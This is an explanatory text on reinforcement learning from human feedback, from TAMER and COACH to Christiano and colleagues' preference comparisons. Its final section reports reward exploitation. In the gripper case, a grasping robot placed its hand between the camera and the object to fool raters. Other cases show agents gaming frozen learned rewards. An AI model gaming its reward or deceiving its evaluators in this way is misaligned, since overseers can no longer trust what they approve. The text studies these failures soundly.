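If a trainer who is correct 80% of the time has praised an action three times and punished it once, Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If the trainer is correct 60% of the time, the same signals give 0.69. If the trainer is correct half the time (C = 0.5), the signals carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5. This is Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5, as in the earlier example of an expert with a fixed error rate.

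If the task also has its own reward, the program multiplies the probabilities based on the trainer's feedback by those from a reinforcement learner, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose the reinforcement learner gives action A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6. The probabilities based on feedback are 0.94 for A and 0.5 for B, which has had no feedback. The products are 0.376 and 0.3, so A ends up with a probability of 0.56 and B with 0.44.

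Griffith and colleagues' method never adds up feedback over time, so repeating a loop of praised actions has no extra value. In their experiments, a program supplied the feedback at chosen levels of accuracy and frequency, so they did not test whether people's signals fit the model. SABL, a related method by Loftin and colleagues, also estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, so it can learn something when the trainer gives no feedback.

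Both methods assume that feedback on an action does not depend on what the agent was doing before. If a trainer praises a mediocre action five times because it is an improvement, policy shaping with C = 0.8 gives that action a 99.9% probability of being right. If the trainer later starts to punish it, five punishments only bring the probability back to 50%.

### The same step, praised and punished

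In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with an online experiment. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing a green area. After every step, they set a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous reward).

The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the green area, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step and only the dog's past behaviour differed.

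| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two dogs, which did not differ significantly from each other. These results contradict a model in which each action has one fixed rating.

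The figures also don't quite fit the idea that people comment on progress. The alright dog did exactly what it had done before, so feedback based only on progress would be close to 0, but the dog received the lowest average score. Participants may have been punishing it for failing to improve. Two of the three results would also fit feedback that simply labels an action right or wrong, since the detour was always worse than the best route, but the praise for the bad dog would not.

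### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value and V(s) the value of the state, both under the agent's current policy. Suppose that three actions in one state lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. The advantage of each depends on which one the agent usually takes:

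| Usual action | Advantage of the worst | Advantage of the middle one | Advantage of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Middle | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Best | −6 | −3 | 0 |

An action of middling quality deserves praise while the agent still takes the worst action, and punishment once the agent has learned the best one. A large improvement deserves more praise than a small one. Praise for the best action shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers use strategies like these.

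Their algorithm is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In ordinary actor-critic learning, the critic's δ equals, on average, the advantage of the action. If a person's feedback f also equals the advantage, it can take the place of δ and the program needs no critic. The update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ is the list of numbers that define the policy, α is the step size and π(s, a) is the probability of the action. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that the agent takes some actions, and so receives feedback on them, more often than others.

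General praise, if uniform, also leaves the rule's average update unchanged. To improve the policy, the feedback only has to equal, on average, Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. A trainer who adds 1 to every signal changes only that amount.

With such feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Real trainers cannot calculate advantages, which would require knowing the agent's policy exactly. They have to estimate the policy by watching the agent, and the dog experiment suggests that their feedback only roughly follows the advantage function.

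### TAMER and COACH on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, one of the researchers, gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. To allow for reaction time, COACH applied each signal to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and gave less weight to the actions before that. With +1 and −1, the weight fell to about 21% for actions a further second back, but with +4 it was still about 83% for actions a further minute back, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once.

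Three of the five behaviours were simple: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near. The trainer taught the other two in parts. To make the robot go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, the trainer separately taught it to approach and then turn away from each object. To teach it to find the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived.

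The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simple ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. After training with the cylinder, for example, it drifted off course when it had to return to the ball.

In a further test, praise caused TAMER to unlearn a behaviour, which shows that this can happen. The trainer used many rapid key presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with one key press, and it drove forward. The rapid presses had added up to a high rating for staying, perhaps 6. The single press counted as a new rating of 1, which pulled the prediction for staying below the one for driving. Under COACH's rule, any positive signal makes the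 action more likely.

The comparison favours COACH, though, because the trainer deliberately used strategies that suit it, such as praising the robot less as it improved. A trainer who knew that TAMER treats signals as ratings could have kept them consistent. The study used one trainer and gave no measure of how much results varied, so it shows that TAMER can fail in this way but not how often it would with ordinary users.

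### Fifteen minutes of bowling

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) kept TAMER's interpretation of feedback but changed the model that predicts it. Earlier TAMER agents used short lists of features. Deep TAMER used a deep neural network to learn to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images, which contain tens of thousands of numbers.

A person cannot give enough feedback to train such a network from scratch, so before the trainer started, the program collected images from random play and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The 76,035 parameters of its compressing half then stayed fixed, so human feedback had to train only the smaller network that turns the compressed image into a predicted rating for each action.

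The error for each recent action is

error = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where h is the feedback and w is the probability that the trainer meant that action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that people respond between 0.2 and 4 seconds after an action, with every delay in that range equally likely. A half-second step that falls entirely within the range has a weight of 0.5/3.8, or 0.13. In 2009, Knox and Stone had merged the recent steps into one training example. Deep TAMER makes each step a separate example, with the full value of h as its target.

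The program also stores these examples and trains on them repeatedly, so one key press can contribute to many updates. Warnell and colleagues did this to speed up learning. It might also reduce the forgetting seen on the TurtleBot, since old feedback stays in the training data.

Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER, and after 15 minutes of feedback the agents played better than humans. Many trainers scored lower than their own agents, an example of people teaching a task they could judge but not do as well. Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and ran on ordinary hardware such as a laptop. Several deep reinforcement learning systems had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 after training that could take days.

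Bowling probably suits Deep TAMER because a trainer can see the result of a throw within seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether people could rate single actions as well in a game where the benefit of a good move appears only minutes later. Deep TAMER needed no simulator while the person was training it, but it used one beforehand to collect the images.

### Which interpretation held up

Later researchers compared the two approaches in theory and on harder tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduces Deep COACH, which extends COACH with a deep neural network and other changes to keep the amount of human feedback low. The experiments compare Deep COACH with the original COACH and Deep TAMER in Minecraft, using agents that learn from raw screen images.

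Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens if a trainer gives a different kind of feedback from the one the designer assumed. They analysed COACH with three kinds: a reward for how desirable the new state is, a label for whether the action was correct, and the advantage. They found that COACH could perform below the optimum with all three, even the advantage, which it was designed to use. A modified version, E-COACH, provably converges with each of them, so a designer would not have to know in advance which kind a trainer will give.

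The proof covers trainers who follow one of these schemes, but the participants in the dog experiment did not clearly follow any of them. Of the interpretations tested, treating human signals as ordinary rewards with little or no discounting failed most clearly, at least in tasks that end at a goal. Treating them as ratings of single actions worked for Nexi and Bowling, even though the dog experiment contradicts the assumption that such ratings stay fixed, possibly because trainers can correct the agent as soon as they see it respond badly. A program can therefore get good results from an inaccurate model of its trainer.

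## Deep networks trained on human comparisons, 2017

Pilarski's prosthetic arm and the COACH robots learned only while a person was giving feedback. That is practical when training takes minutes, but deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented a method that did not require constant feedback. People compared pairs of short video clips, one neural network learned a reward from their choices, and another learned to control the robot using that reward. Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012, on much smaller tasks.

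### Three processes at once

In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe the system as three processes that run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The program cuts segments of 1 to 2 seconds out of the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person.
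3. The program fits the reward network to the person's answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps practising with the latest learned reward while the person watches clips, and the reward changes as new answers arrive. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned to do a backflip. The policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, while the person spent less than an hour on about 900 comparisons. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw about 45 minutes of movement, or roughly 1% of the total.

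For each pair, the person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". For the others, the reward network predicts a reward for every step of each clip and adds these up. A robot clip has 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two totals into a probability for the person's answer, and the penalty is again the negative logarithm of that probability (the cross-entropy loss). A tie counts as half an answer for each clip, so the penalty is lowest (0.69) when the two totals are equal and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1.

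One answer doesn't show which steps made a clip better. But the network has to fit hundreds of answers with a single function of observations and actions, so it tends to give higher rewards to the kinds of steps that occur mostly in preferred clips. The sum of rewards over a clip does not discount later steps, which assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

### A 10% chance of a random answer

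The plain Bradley-Terry formula leaves almost no room for mistakes when one clip is much better, but people do press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the formula becomes

P(1 preferred to 2) = 0.9 × exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)) + 0.05

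Suppose the network predicts a return 10 higher for clip 1 than for clip 2, and the person chooses clip 2. The plain formula gives this answer a probability of about 0.000045 and a penalty of 10. With the error term, the probability is about 0.05 and the penalty is 3.

| Predicted gap | Penalty for a contrary answer, plain formula | Penalty with the error term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
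| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 |

The difference in training is larger than it looks in the table, because the program adjusts the network according to how steeply the penalty changes with the gap. Under the plain formula, at a gap of 10, one contrary answer pushes the gap down as strongly as about 22,000 agreeing answers push it up. With the error term, 19 agreeing answers balance one contrary answer.

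A gap of 10 requires an average difference of only a third of a point per step over 30 steps. If a person misjudged one in 20 obvious pairs, the plain formula would fit best with a gap of about 2.9 for those pairs, no matter how much better one clip was, so the network would underestimate large differences. With the error term, the network can predict a large gap despite occasional mistakes. A single mistake also cannot rule out the right reward, as it can in the threshold model of Akrour and colleagues.

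Christiano and colleagues list the error term among the changes that helped in early experiments, but they did not publish a comparison with and without it or explain why they chose 10%.

### Three reward networks

In the robot tasks, a reward network has two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between them. A typical run has only 700 answers, so the network could fit the answers perfectly without learning anything that applies to new clips.

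For each network, the program holds back 1/e of the answers, about 37%, from training and uses them to test the network. It also penalises large weights, and adjusts this penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio would be a sign that the network is memorising its training answers, and a ratio close to 1 would suggest that the penalty is stricter than necessary.

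The system uses an ensemble of three such networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. The system puts the networks' predictions on a common scale and averages them to get the learned reward.

The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person next. It draws ten candidate pairs for every pair it will show, predicts the person's answer with each network, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The table gives three invented examples, with each network's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

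| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clip clearly better | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Networks disagree | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Identical clips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This rule avoids the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues later found in volume removal, because identical clips get a variance of zero. It resembles Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement, but uses reward networks instead of sampled policies. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer would be, as APRIL does.

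The program collects a quarter of the comparisons at the beginning, using clips from a policy with random weights, and the rest at a declining rate. After T simulated steps, the rate is 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) of its initial value, so it has halved by 2 million steps and fallen to a quarter by 6 million. The early comparisons give the policy a reasonable reward to start with, and the later ones cover behaviour that appears only once the policy has improved.

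### Training on a reward that keeps changing

The robot policies trained with trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. TRPO collects trajectories with the current policy and uses them to estimate how much a different policy would improve on it:

estimate = average of (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) × A(s, a)

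Here π_old(a|s) and π_new(a|s) are the probabilities of an action under the old and new policies, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage under the old policy. If an action has an advantage of 3 and the new policy raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.3, its contribution rises from 3 to 4.5.

The estimate uses only states that the old policy visited, so it could be misleading for a very different policy, which might end up in other states. TRPO therefore picks the policy with the highest estimate among those close to the old one. It keeps them close by limiting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that limited policy updates in Wirth and colleagues' 2016 method. Schulman and colleagues proved that a stricter version of this procedure never makes the policy worse. In practice, people use an approximation that takes larger steps, and in Schulman and colleagues' experiments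 the policy still tended to improve steadily.

Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward. They kept settings that had worked for ordinary rewards, except for the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy random. Without enough randomness, a policy may settle on one way of moving and never try the movement that a later version of the reward would favour.

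They shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and also rescaled it to a standard deviation of 1. Without the rescaling, the balance between the reward and the other settings could change during training. For example, an entropy bonus of 0.01 counts for more when the rewards are small.

Details like these can stop the system from working. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding it as a side project, using Atari games and simpler tasks. He expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. For a couple of those months, training failed because of errors in normalising the rewards and images, although the reward network predicted the answers well. Later, correcting a different error in the reward network broke training with no apparent change in prediction accuracy. A network can therefore be good at predicting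 which clip a person prefers and still provide a poor reward for training a policy.

### Why the robots could no longer fail early

In the standard versions of several of the robot tasks, a run ends as soon as the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues removed this rule because it reveals part of the goal. If the reward is positive at every step and falling ends the run, the robot earns more total reward by staying upright, even if the reward network has learned nothing about posture.

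The documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, describes how tasks with variable run lengths can make learning easier. On the standard cart-pole and mountain car tasks, any constant reward with the right sign leads to the best policy, so a program only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. The documentation also cites an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which an imitation learning algorithm reached a third of an expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations, because its learned reward was biased towards the right sign. By default, the library blocks training with the 2017 method on tasks where the length of a run can vary.

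In the modified robot tasks, a run continues after a fall, and the true reward includes a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The learner has to discover this penalty from the answers, as it does the rest of the reward. Christiano and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for using a lot of force at the joints, since a person watching a video can't see how much force a motor applies.

### Eight simulated robots

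The eight tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Six involved moving robots or a robot arm, and two were versions of the cart-pole, which Christiano and colleagues included as examples of the tasks in earlier work. A person answered 700 queries for each task, which takes 35 minutes to an hour at 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

| Task | What the instructions asked people to prefer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
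| Hopper (one leg) | Movement to the right, then height | Contractors |
| Walker (two legs) | Movement to the right, then height | Contractors |
| Swimmer (a jointed chain) | Fast movement to the right | Contractors |
| Cheetah (a two-legged runner) | Fast movement to the right | One of the researchers |
| Ant (four legs) | Standing upright, then speed to the right | Contractors |
| Reacher (an arm) | A green dot on the arm close to a red target | One of the researchers |
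| Pendulum | The pole pointing roughly upwards | Contractors |
| Double pendulum | Both poles upwards, and the cart near the centre | Contractors |

The contractors did not know the tasks or the algorithm beforehand, but they had precise instructions. The instructions for the double pendulum even specified that being high for part of the clip and low for the rest was worse than staying at an intermediate height throughout. The experiments therefore test whether people can apply a given criterion by eye, quickly and several hundred times in a row. They provide less evidence about people who have only a vague idea of what they want.

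For comparison, a simulated expert answered 350, 700 or 1,400 queries by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The benchmark was ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward.

With 700 answers, the system came close to the benchmark on all eight tasks, though training was less stable and the results varied more. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than simulated ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task.

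With 1,400 simulated answers, the system did slightly better than it did with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may guide the policy better because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. In the conference version, they add that the cause may instead be changes in the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus, in which case the advantage would have little to do with learning from comparisons.

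On the Ant task, the human answers led to significantly better results than the simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the instructions told people to judge clips first by whether the robot was standing upright. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful. The result suggests that a well-chosen rule for comparing clips can teach a task better than the reward used to measure success. It doesn't show that human judgement was needed, since the researchers wrote the rule and a program that followed it might have done just as well.

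The comparison between people and the simulated expert is also rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs. On the Hopper task, one contractor did not follow the planned schedule, which made progress irregular.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, show how much chance can affect such runs. They trained the Cheetah with TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A single run is even less reliable than an average of five, so a difference in results between human and simulated answers on any one task could easily be due to chance.

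The benchmark also depends on the software. Henderson and colleagues obtained average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the Cheetah from three implementations of TRPO, using networks of the same size. Coming close to ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore more impressive with some implementations than with others. The results on all eight tasks together are still good evidence that several hundred comparisons can replace the reward on tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence about the exact value of a human answer.

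### A backflip and a one-legged run

The benchmark tasks already had rewards, so Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no reward. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 queries and less than an hour of human time. The Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 queries, also in under an hour.

The paper describes these as behaviours for which it is unclear how to write a reward. OpenAI did write one for the backflip, however, and published it alongside the results:

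reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll is the speed at which the robot rotates backwards, effort combines the motor commands with the joint speeds, and backslide is the speed of backward movement. The formula took two hours to write, and the robot learned to flip using it. OpenAI considered this flip much less elegant than the one taught through comparisons, and published videos of both. Nothing in the formula rewards a clean landing, but a person comparing clips could take landings into account without defining them.

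This is a fair illustration of the method's appeal, but it is a single example. The researchers judged the elegance of both flips themselves and, according to the paper, had also given the feedback for the new behaviours. Leike and colleagues nonetheless cite the backflip as something a non-expert could teach.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents to play seven Atari games from screen images, with 5,500 human answers per game. On most games, the agents improved a good deal, and training with human answers worked about as well as training with simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people played better than one trained by the standard algorithm with the true reward, because people gave credit for progress towards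 overtaking a car.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time and training again to see what each part contributed. On the robot tasks, they used 700 simulated answers and averaged the results over five runs. The simulated expert made no mistakes, so these tests couldn't have shown the benefit of the 10% error term.

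On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement among the three networks led to worse performance than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that the networks disagree most about odd movements that the policy rarely makes, so the answers improve the reward where it matters least. Wilson and colleagues had also found that the benefit of active selection varied by task, from large to almost none.

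The effect of the ensemble is harder to judge. Disagreement can't be measured with a single network, so the version without an ensemble also chose its queries at random. It can be compared fairly only with the version that kept three networks and chose queries at random. The paper plots both results but does not discuss what the extra networks contributed.

The system would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well with one-step clips as with clips of 15 to 60 steps, because comparing two single steps provides information about much less behaviour. Confusion on the expert's part can't explain the difference, since the simulated expert knows the exact reward of a single step.

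Very short clips have another disadvantage when people judge them. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand any clip, however short, so a very short clip can take almost as long to judge as a slightly longer one. Above a certain length, the judging time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length, which were 1 to 2 seconds long.

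They also tried training the reward network on scores instead of comparisons. The program gave the network the true reward for each clip, and the network learned to predict it. A score contains more information than a comparison, but learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks.

Comparisons probably worked better than scores on the robot tasks because the size of the rewards varies so much. The penalty for the network trained on scores was the squared error. If a clip's true total is 200 and the network predicts 180, the penalty is 400. If the true total is 2 and the network predicts 0, the penalty is only 4, although the network has missed the reward entirely. Training then concentrates on the clips with large totals. The penalty for a comparison depends only on the difference between two predictions and, with the error term, is never more than about 3. On the Atari games,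 where the program reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

The test used exact scores from a program, so it does not directly address the argument by Daniel and colleagues for using ratings, which was that people can convey more with a number than with a choice. Christiano and colleagues report that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring, especially on the robot tasks, but they publish no figures on this. In the ablations, the most serious failures occurred in a version that gathered all its answers at the start of training.

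### What had changed since 2014

Akrour and colleagues' methods of 2011 and 2012 grouped the robot's sensor readings into clusters automatically, so it is not quite accurate to call their features hand-coded, as Christiano and colleagues do. But the clusters stayed the same whatever the expert preferred, and the score had to be a weighted sum of the time spent in each. A deep network can learn which combinations of readings matter to the person.

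Christiano and colleagues note that a much simpler model could have learned the true rewards for the robot tasks, which were all simple polynomials of the robots' positions, speeds and distances. They used a deep network so that the same system could also learn behaviours like the backflip. The Atari games were a harder test because the reward network received only images as input.

The policies were also far more complex. The earlier tasks had a few dimensions or a small number of states, while some of the new robots had dozens of degrees of freedom. The system had no table of transitions for calculating a good policy and could not place the robot in a chosen state, so it needed far more practice than the e-puck or the Nao. That much practice was feasible only because it took place in a simulator.

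Christiano and colleagues also collected far more answers, by their estimate about a hundred times as many as Akrour and colleagues, who had needed between 2 and about 30. They estimate that human time rose less than tenfold, because each answer required only a glance at two short clips. In the 2014 bicycle task, the expert had to judge whole runs, and a successful one lasted 30,000 steps, or several minutes of riding. The comparison of human time is partly hypothetical, because in most of the earlier experiments a program gave the answers instead of a person.

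Christiano and colleagues also compared the cost of human time with the cost of computing. Training an agent on one Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost around $25. Giving the roughly 5,000 answers took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns.

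## When agents exploited the learned reward, 2017 to 2026

The version of the 2017 system that failed most seriously collected all its answers at the start of training. Its failure is an example of reward exploitation, which is behaviour that scores well on the learned reward but serves the person's actual aim badly.

Exploitation follows from the way these systems learn. The program fits the reward to behaviour that someone has already judged. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that nobody has judged, where the learned reward is only an extrapolation. Errors in the extrapolation don't cancel out, because the policy avoids behaviour that is scored too low but practises behaviour that is scored too high and gets better at it.

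### A spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a mistake of this kind in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. A simplified version shows how the mistake arises. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the patient's mouth, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward is −|x|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth.

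In every clip the expert judges, the spoon is in front of the face, where |x| = x. A reward of −x therefore fits the expert's answers exactly as well as −|x| does, and so does any mixture of the two.

| Spoon position | True reward, −\|x\| | Learned reward, −x | Learned reward, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
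| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 | 0 |

If the learned reward puts a weight of a on −|x| and 1 − a on −x, its value at distance d behind the mouth is (1 − 2a)d. When a is below one half, the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further back, so a policy that maximises it pushes the spoon past the head. A penalty on large weights would favour an equal split, which gives every position behind the mouth the same reward as feeding the patient. Testing the reward on held-out clips does not expose the error, because the spoon is in front of the face in those clips too.

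A single comparison could reveal the flaw in a reward of −x. Suppose one clip shows the spoon 10 cm behind the mouth, another shows it 5 cm in front, and the expert picks the second. The clips score +10 and −5, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the expert's choice a probability of about 0.0000003. Fitting this choice would move weight to −|x|. But the expert can make this comparison only if the robot has already put the spoon behind the mouth and the program is still collecting comparisons.

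### All the answers at the start

In one test by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated expert gave feedback only on clips from the beginning of training, including 5,000 answers on each Atari game. The learned reward then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

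An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. The simulated expert made no mistakes, so human error was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training rather than once beforehand.

However, the test changed two things at once. People stopped giving feedback, and the feedback they had given covered only the agent's early, unskilled behaviour. A reward also fitted to skilled behaviour might have been safe to use without further updates.

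### Freezing a reward that had worked

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games. The agents first imitated an expert's demonstrations and then learned from preferences, with up to 6,800 answers over 50 million steps. For each game, the researchers took the reward network from the most successful run, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. That network had learned from clips of an agent at every stage, from beginner to competent player.

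Agents trained on the frozen reward did not play significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward kept learning. They played much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the actual score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute these loopholes partly to timing. The learned rewards usually matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they could be right in total but slightly early or late. If a network gives its reward just before the agent picks up an object, the agent could approach and back away repeatedly without ever picking it up. Comparisons also convey little about how much two clips differ in reward, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100.

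With continued feedback, the agents still exploited the reward at times, especially when some answers were wrong, but only temporarily. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and the expert rejected it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen. A learned reward is therefore reliable mainly for the agent whose behaviour was used to correct it, and a new agent may find faults that the first never found.

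When feedback is less frequent, an agent can also exploit a fault in the learned reward for longer before anyone sees it. The simulated expert answered every 100,000 steps, while human contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or once every 1.2 million steps.

### When the person is fooled

Continued feedback helps only if the person can recognise the bad behaviour. OpenAI's 2017 post described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing clips approved, and the reward network correctly predicted their approval. More comparisons of clips from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. It reported that this dealt with the problem but published no figures.

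Bad behaviour scored highly in both the spoon and gripper cases, but for different reasons. One way to tell the two errors apart is to show the person a clip of the behaviour. If the person rejects it, the fitted model is wrong, and the answer helps to correct the model. If the person approves, their judgement is wrong, and a better view or clearer instructions may help where more comparisons would not.

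The people giving feedback can also have a different aim from the one researchers measure. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The annotators also gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated errors at those rates did little harm in most games but seriously reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

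Christiano and colleagues dropped the usual penalty on torques, the turning forces at the joints, because torques are not visible from any camera angle. The reward network received the robot's actions as input, so it could have learned to penalise force, but the answers contained no information about it. Dropping the penalty made the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning fairer, but readers cannot tell from the published scores whether the robots used far more force than they needed. Excessive force can damage the motors of a physical robot, so an engineer would have to limit it separately.

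### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

Tien and colleagues studied errors of the fitted model more systematically in three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and larger robots had to feed a patient or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. To produce runs of varying quality, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair among 324 runs by true reward, which gave 52,326 answers, about 75 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used per robot task.

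| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one. On the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from the training algorithm.

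The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training runs. The network therefore learned a small bonus for speed, and the policy collected it by spinning the arm faster than in any training run. Researchers call this causal confusion because the model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning.

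Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward has to use. More comparisons did help with feeding, raising success from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set. Success at itch scratching never exceeded about 1% until the researchers gave the network an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly, which raised it sharply.

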